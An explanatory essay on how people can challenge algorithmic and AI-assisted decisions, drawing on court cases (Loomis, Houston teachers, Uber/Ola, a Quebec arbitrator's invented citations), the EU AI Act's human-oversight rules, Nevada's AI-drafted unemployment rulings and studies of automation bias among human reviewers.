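Two American cases show that courts can treat secret scores very differently. In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

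Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his sex into account. An expert testified that the court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *State v. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). It ruled that judges may consider the scores, but may not use them to set the severity of a sentence or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The sentencing judge had given other reasons for the sentence and later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

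The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the decision was unanimous and that the tool's developer hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge's later assurance is the weakest part of the reasoning. He may well have been sincere, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, and Loomis had no way to test the claim.

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret even from the district. Courthouse News reports that the district aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that a teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

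The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) applied a rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error. The Houston school district admitted that it never checked the scores it used in dismissals and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The union's expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the software than any teacher. The judge noted that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score, and let the claim go to trial. The district settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

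The courts gave the teachers' jobs more protection than Loomis's liberty, and the main difference between the cases was how much the score mattered. The Wisconsin court accepted that other factors supported Loomis's sentence, while Houston had told some teachers that it was dismissing them because of their scores. Loomis could also check the answers and criminal record that went into his assessment, though not how COMPAS weighted them. The Houston judge decided only that the teachers' claim was strong enough for a trial, whereas the ruling against Loomis was final.

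The Houston case, which is not on Stewart's list, doesn't fit his pattern. The teachers succeeded because nobody could check the scores, and they didn't have to prove that any score was wrong.

### Appeals outside court

Most challenges never reach a court. One large example is appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. KFF, a health research organisation, reported that in 2023 these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

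People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so we can't conclude that four in five of all denials were wrong. The reversals amount to just under 10% of all denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have survived an appeal. Some reversals probably happened because a doctor sent in a document missing from the first request, which is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. The figures also don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people. But they suggest that a person with a plausible objection should appeal, and that the largest loss is among the 88% of denials that nobody challenges.

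### Scoring a system in advance

Moreira and colleagues have tried to measure how open a system is to challenge before anyone brings one. They group more than 20 criteria under human, technical, legal and organisational headings, from support in several languages to secure logs and protection against retaliation. A questionnaire then gives the system points for eight properties, and a formula combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

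score = Σ weight × (points ÷ maximum points)

Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenges, traceability and safeguards have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and the ease of contesting and the quality of explanations 0.07 each.

The main example is a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Doctors can dispute its results but patients can't, and only IT staff can read the logs. The system scores 0.551. The easiest improvements, such as telling patients about their rights, would raise the score to 0.622, and more demanding ones, such as outside audits, would raise it to 0.927.

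The questionnaire is a useful checklist, but its total score can mislead because strength in one property makes up for weakness in another. A system that nobody is allowed to challenge could still score 0.81 by doing well on everything else. A minimum for each property would prevent this. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes how often challenges succeed for the group that fares worst, which is close to what a refused applicant would want to know. The questionnaire omits this rate. It gives an organisation one point for publishing statistics on past challenges, which adds 0.007 to the score regardless of how often those challenges succeeded.

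## Human reviewers and reasons written by AI

When the applicant disputes the Halden Furniture entry, the lender passes her letter to a human reviewer. If he signs whatever the system proposes, the lender can explain its original decision but not its decision on her dispute.

### How review becomes a formality

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Cofone reports in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims got no information about why a family had received its score. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. A reviewer who knows only that a claim is "high risk" has nothing specific to disagree with and must either investigate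 the whole claim or go along with the score.

Workload has a similar effect. If the lender's reviewer has 80 files to check in an eight-hour day, he has six minutes for each, which leaves little time to ask Halden Furniture for a date of birth.

Some wrong decisions never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public bodies check AI systems, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs those bodies send for review. Suppose the lender has an employee review every application the model scores between 57% and 63%. The applicant's 55% falls outside that range, so nobody would open her file unless she complained. The false entry is the only reason her application looks like a fairly clear refusal.

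When a person reviews an AI's output, the explanation can be wrong about who made the decision. A letter based on the model's score leaves out the reviewer, and one that a language model drafts in the reviewer's name may describe reasoning that no person did.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must allow people to oversee them "effectively". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

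- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Both duties start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

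Article 14 lists things a reviewer must be able to do, but doesn't require the reviewer to do any of them in a particular case. A lender could give its reviewer a clear interface, training and an override button, and then argue that it had complied even if the reviewer never opened a disputed file.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making providers responsible for reviewers' awareness of the bias, when many of the causes, such as motivation and the organisation of work, are under the deployer's control. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system may require knowing the right decision, and often nobody does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise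 finds no clear standard for when oversight is effective. The refused loan is an easier case because anyone can check who missed the payment.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the second person helps only if both actually check.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

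Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by drivers, and two employees on a risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. Four drivers who had lost their accounts sued under the GDPR, arguing that the software had made the decision. A Dutch court rejected this argument in 2021 because the two employees had made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, says that Uber's internal protocols told employees to analyse facts besides the software's findings. But Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not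 shown that the manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and the court accepted that a human had really been involved. He therefore lost his claim about automated decision-making, and he also failed to show that Uber had wrongly refused him information. The court had limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. This seems right, because a driver who has been interviewed still needs to know what the software found. Article 86 of the AI Act, which legislators added later, would fill much of that gap.

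The court ruled the same day in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the title is wrong, since the cases were about data) reports that both companies had to disclose the information behind drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles". Metikoš adds that Ola had to give drivers complete enough information to understand the reasons for a decision.

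In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the rulings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations for suspected fraud or low ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, attributes the fine to a "complete absence" of human intervention. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

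The most useful part of the 2023 ruling for our applicant is that Uber had to show what its employees did, because the drivers could hardly have proved what happened inside Uber's offices. By the same reasoning, the lender can't rely on its reviewer's signature to show what the reviewer did. The EU's Court of Justice took a compatible view later that year in SCHUFA, where it considered how strongly a lender had relied on a score.

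### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

One remedy for reviews that are only a formality is to show reviewers why the system reached its output. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's answers made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

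Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He wanted agencies to adopt a system only after producing evidence that the proposed oversight works.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes other early studies that support him. In one experiment, a score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In another, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. But people don't always defer. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, but then drifted back.

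More recent experiments also find that people defer to wrong outputs, though not always to most of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the 46 but gave them no meaningful gain on the 76. This pattern did not appear in another group, who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. The experiment tested different kinds of help, not explanations, but it suggests a better procedure for the lender, in which the reviewer decides whose missed payment it was before seeing the score.

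*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more favourable results. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, and a reviewer must check that the person suing has met a series of requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People working with the assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

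A rise in a reviewer's overall accuracy can hide a fall in the number of wrong refusals he catches, which is the result that matters to someone who has been wrongly refused. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 disputed refusals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, he confirms 72 of the right ones and overturns 5 of the wrong ones, so he gets 77 cases right. With persuasive explanations, he confirms 81 of the right ones and overturns 3 of the wrong ones. He gets 84 cases right, but leaves two more wrong refusals in place. A lender that tests its reviewers should therefore report separately how many wrong refusals they catch.

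The type of explanation probably matters a lot. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help unless they let a person verify the answer. The same year, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People relied less on wrong answers when checking was easy enough or paid well enough to be worth the effort. The lender's reviewer can check "Halden Furniture, €85, March" by calling the company, but "Payment history: −0.8" gives him nothing to verify. The experiment with chat assistants by He and colleagues suggests that making an explanation friendlier doesn't make up for a lack of anything to check.

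### An arbitrator's invented authorities

Reviewers can now delegate the writing to AI as well as the analysis. *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, began when a care provider claimed about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for beds it had made available. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The association representing the provider sent its notice almost three years after the authority's final refusal, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

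The arbitrator supported his legal analysis with a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The case numbers he gave for the court decisions led to unrelated rulings. The health authority objected that nobody had provided expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI, but Justice Martin Sheehan needed only to find it more likely than not. Because the ruling had no other legal support, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

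The arbitrator may well have reached the right result. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement, and Sheehan rejected the argument that this one was against public policy. He could not overturn an award just because its reasoning was poor, but he could intervene because the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed to, in which the arbitrator they chose would decide.

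The invented authorities are strong evidence that software wrote those passages and that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence about who chose the outcome. The arbitrator might have decided that the claim was late before he opened a chatbot. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who had looked up the cases would have found they didn't exist and might have reconsidered.

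Sheehan did not hold that every award with a wrong citation, or every use of AI for drafting, must have the same result. A court might excuse minimal use of AI, or its use on a less important issue. On an ordinary appeal or judicial review, it might also uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the procedural fault. Decision-makers may use clerks, research assistants and translators, and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons.

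Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads the ruling more strictly, as adding AI to the list of those who may not write a decision-maker's reasons. Some tribunals do forbid it. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *President's speech* quotes an Australian code of conduct that bars the tribunal's members from using generative AI to produce any part of their reasons. A ban is clear but may be hard to enforce, because the parties might never have suspected the arbitrator of using AI if the software had cited real cases.

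### Nevada's five-minute rulings

The state of Nevada itself planned to delegate the drafting of unemployment appeal rulings to AI. People who are refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a $2.6 million system, run by Google, that reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign before it takes effect. The state does not ask claimants for their consent. *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece in the same publication, reports that the agency has rolled out the system and that claimants can't opt out.

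Nevada has serious reasons to use the system, because unemployed people need the money quickly and the state built up a huge backlog of appeals during the pandemic. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) reports that the system cut turnaround times by up to 75%, and stresses that referees keep full authority over the decision. But the document is an award entry, and the agency was still testing the system on old appeals in early 2026, so the figure is very unlikely to describe ordinary use.

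The time savings may also be uneven. The system can produce a ruling in five minutes, and an agency spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, an appeal takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so the simplest cases might take longer with AI. The large savings come from complex cases, where a referee with half an hour for review would probably have to rely on the system's account of the evidence.

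Nevada's contract requires the system to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. That still allows 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees catch 60 of them, 40 people get a wrong ruling signed by a referee. The test may also be too lenient if the workers see the system's ruling before forming their own view, because they are then open to the same automation bias as the referees.

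*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes a news report on an agency whose referees sign a draft if they agree with it and have to revise it if they don't. The agency then investigates any discrepancy. The investigation could improve the system, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The agency could reduce the pressure to agree by also examining a random sample of cases where the referee agreed.

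A wrong ruling may be hard to correct in court. Experts cited by Pasquale warn that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts usually justify this deference on questions of fact by noting that the referee heard the witnesses. That justification is much weaker if software decided which witness to believe and the referee only read its draft.

### Whether the official must do the thinking

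Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that in many cases the responsible official must think the decision through, not just approve the result. He makes an exception for simple matters with little at stake, such as an online application for a fishing licence. His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island, where First Nations women considered the land sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that he had to consider the representations himself. Assistants could help him find out what they contained, but Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice".

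The same court later inferred, in *Carrascalao* (2017), that a minister had not properly considered whether to cancel two men's visas, because he had too little time to do so. He had no more than 43 minutes to decide both cases, with more than 700 pages of material before him.

Pasquale adds that a language model is not like a human clerk because it only predicts the next piece of text and can't feel what a refusal does to someone. The point about prediction is weak, since how developers train a model doesn't establish how good its analysis is. The argument from *Tickner* is stronger because it doesn't depend on the quality of the draft. Even a brilliant summary would have left the minister without his own view of what the women had submitted.

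American law offers less help. Pasquale notes that it lacks the British and Australian doctrine under which people can challenge officials who fail to exercise their own discretion. The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the officer who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift it first. But in 1941, in the same dispute, the Court disapproved of questioning the officer about how he had reached his decision. So a Nevada claimant who suspects that a referee merely signed the AI's draft would find that hard to prove.

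Paul Daly, a Canadian law professor, is more optimistic about AI. In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post about the Quebec case on his blog Administrative Law Matters, he suggests that AI could help officials give clearer and better-justified reasons than they could alone. He also warns that a lazy official might let it make the decision. If a ruling contains invented authorities or other signs of AI, he thinks a court could require the decision-maker to explain how they used it and hand over their prompts. Tribunals could also provide their own AI systems that mark the text the systems generate.

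*Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, goes further, arguing that courts could accept even a decision made by AI under *Vavilov*, the Canadian Supreme Court's leading case on reasons. On this view, a court should ask whether the stated reasons are cogent, not how they were produced. The article relies on experiments in which language models, given the parties' submissions and the relevant law, wrote persuasive and legally grounded reasons.

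Such a rule would treat people and machines alike, and a claimant might prefer a careful ruling written by AI to two careless lines from an official. But *Vavilov* also requires the decision-maker to have actually justified the outcome, and language models don't reliably report what drove their answers. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing* argues that AI-written reasons should be excluded from administrative decisions because generative AI can't reliably identify the grounds for a decision.

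Much of this disagreement could be settled if the referee read the evidence and wrote down her findings and reasons before software turned her notes into a clear ruling. The claimant would get most of the benefit Daly describes, and the referee would still do the thinking herself instead of starting from the software's conclusion. Writing the notes would reduce the time Nevada saves, but they needn't be long. The English inspector in *Porter* gave adequate reasons in a few paragraphs.

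### What an explanation should include about the reviewer

Suppose the lender's reviewer confirms our applicant's refusal and writes, "I have carefully reviewed your case and agree with the original decision." She can't challenge his review because she doesn't know what he did. The reply needs four facts about it:

| What the reply must cover | What the reviewer could write | What it lets her argue |
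|---|---|---|
| What he saw | "I read your letter and the credit bureau's entry. I did not see Halden Furniture's own records." | He never looked at the evidence that would settle the question. |
| What he could change | "I can remove an entry and approve a loan." | He had the power to fix the mistake. If he hadn't, she could argue that the review was a formality. |
| What he changed | "I left the entry and the refusal as they were." | The missed payment still counts against her, so she must contest the entry again. |
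| Why | "The name on the entry matches yours." | A matching name can't tell her apart from her namesake. |

The lender's software could write "I read your letter" for a reviewer who hadn't. The lender should therefore check these answers against its logs, which can show which documents the reviewer opened and when, whether he saw the score first, and who drafted the reply. If he opened the applicant's letter at 10:42 and confirmed the refusal at 10:43, she has grounds to doubt that he considered it. The short time doesn't prove that he didn't, because an obvious case may take only a minute. Keeping these logs also means monitoring an employee closely, so the lender should collect only what an applicant might need to challenge a decision.

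An approval in a log doesn't by itself show whether the reviewer checked the case carefully or just signed off, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out about people who check the work of AI research systems. The reviewer's record across many cases is more informative. Suppose one in 20 disputed refusals is wrong, and he has confirmed 200 in a row. If he caught every mistake, the chance of that happening would be less than 1 in 28,000. The lender could also add test files with known errors to his work, including a few with debts that belong to someone with the same name as the applicant, and count how many errors he finds. An ombudsman could ask for that count when the lender claims that a human checked an applicant's case.
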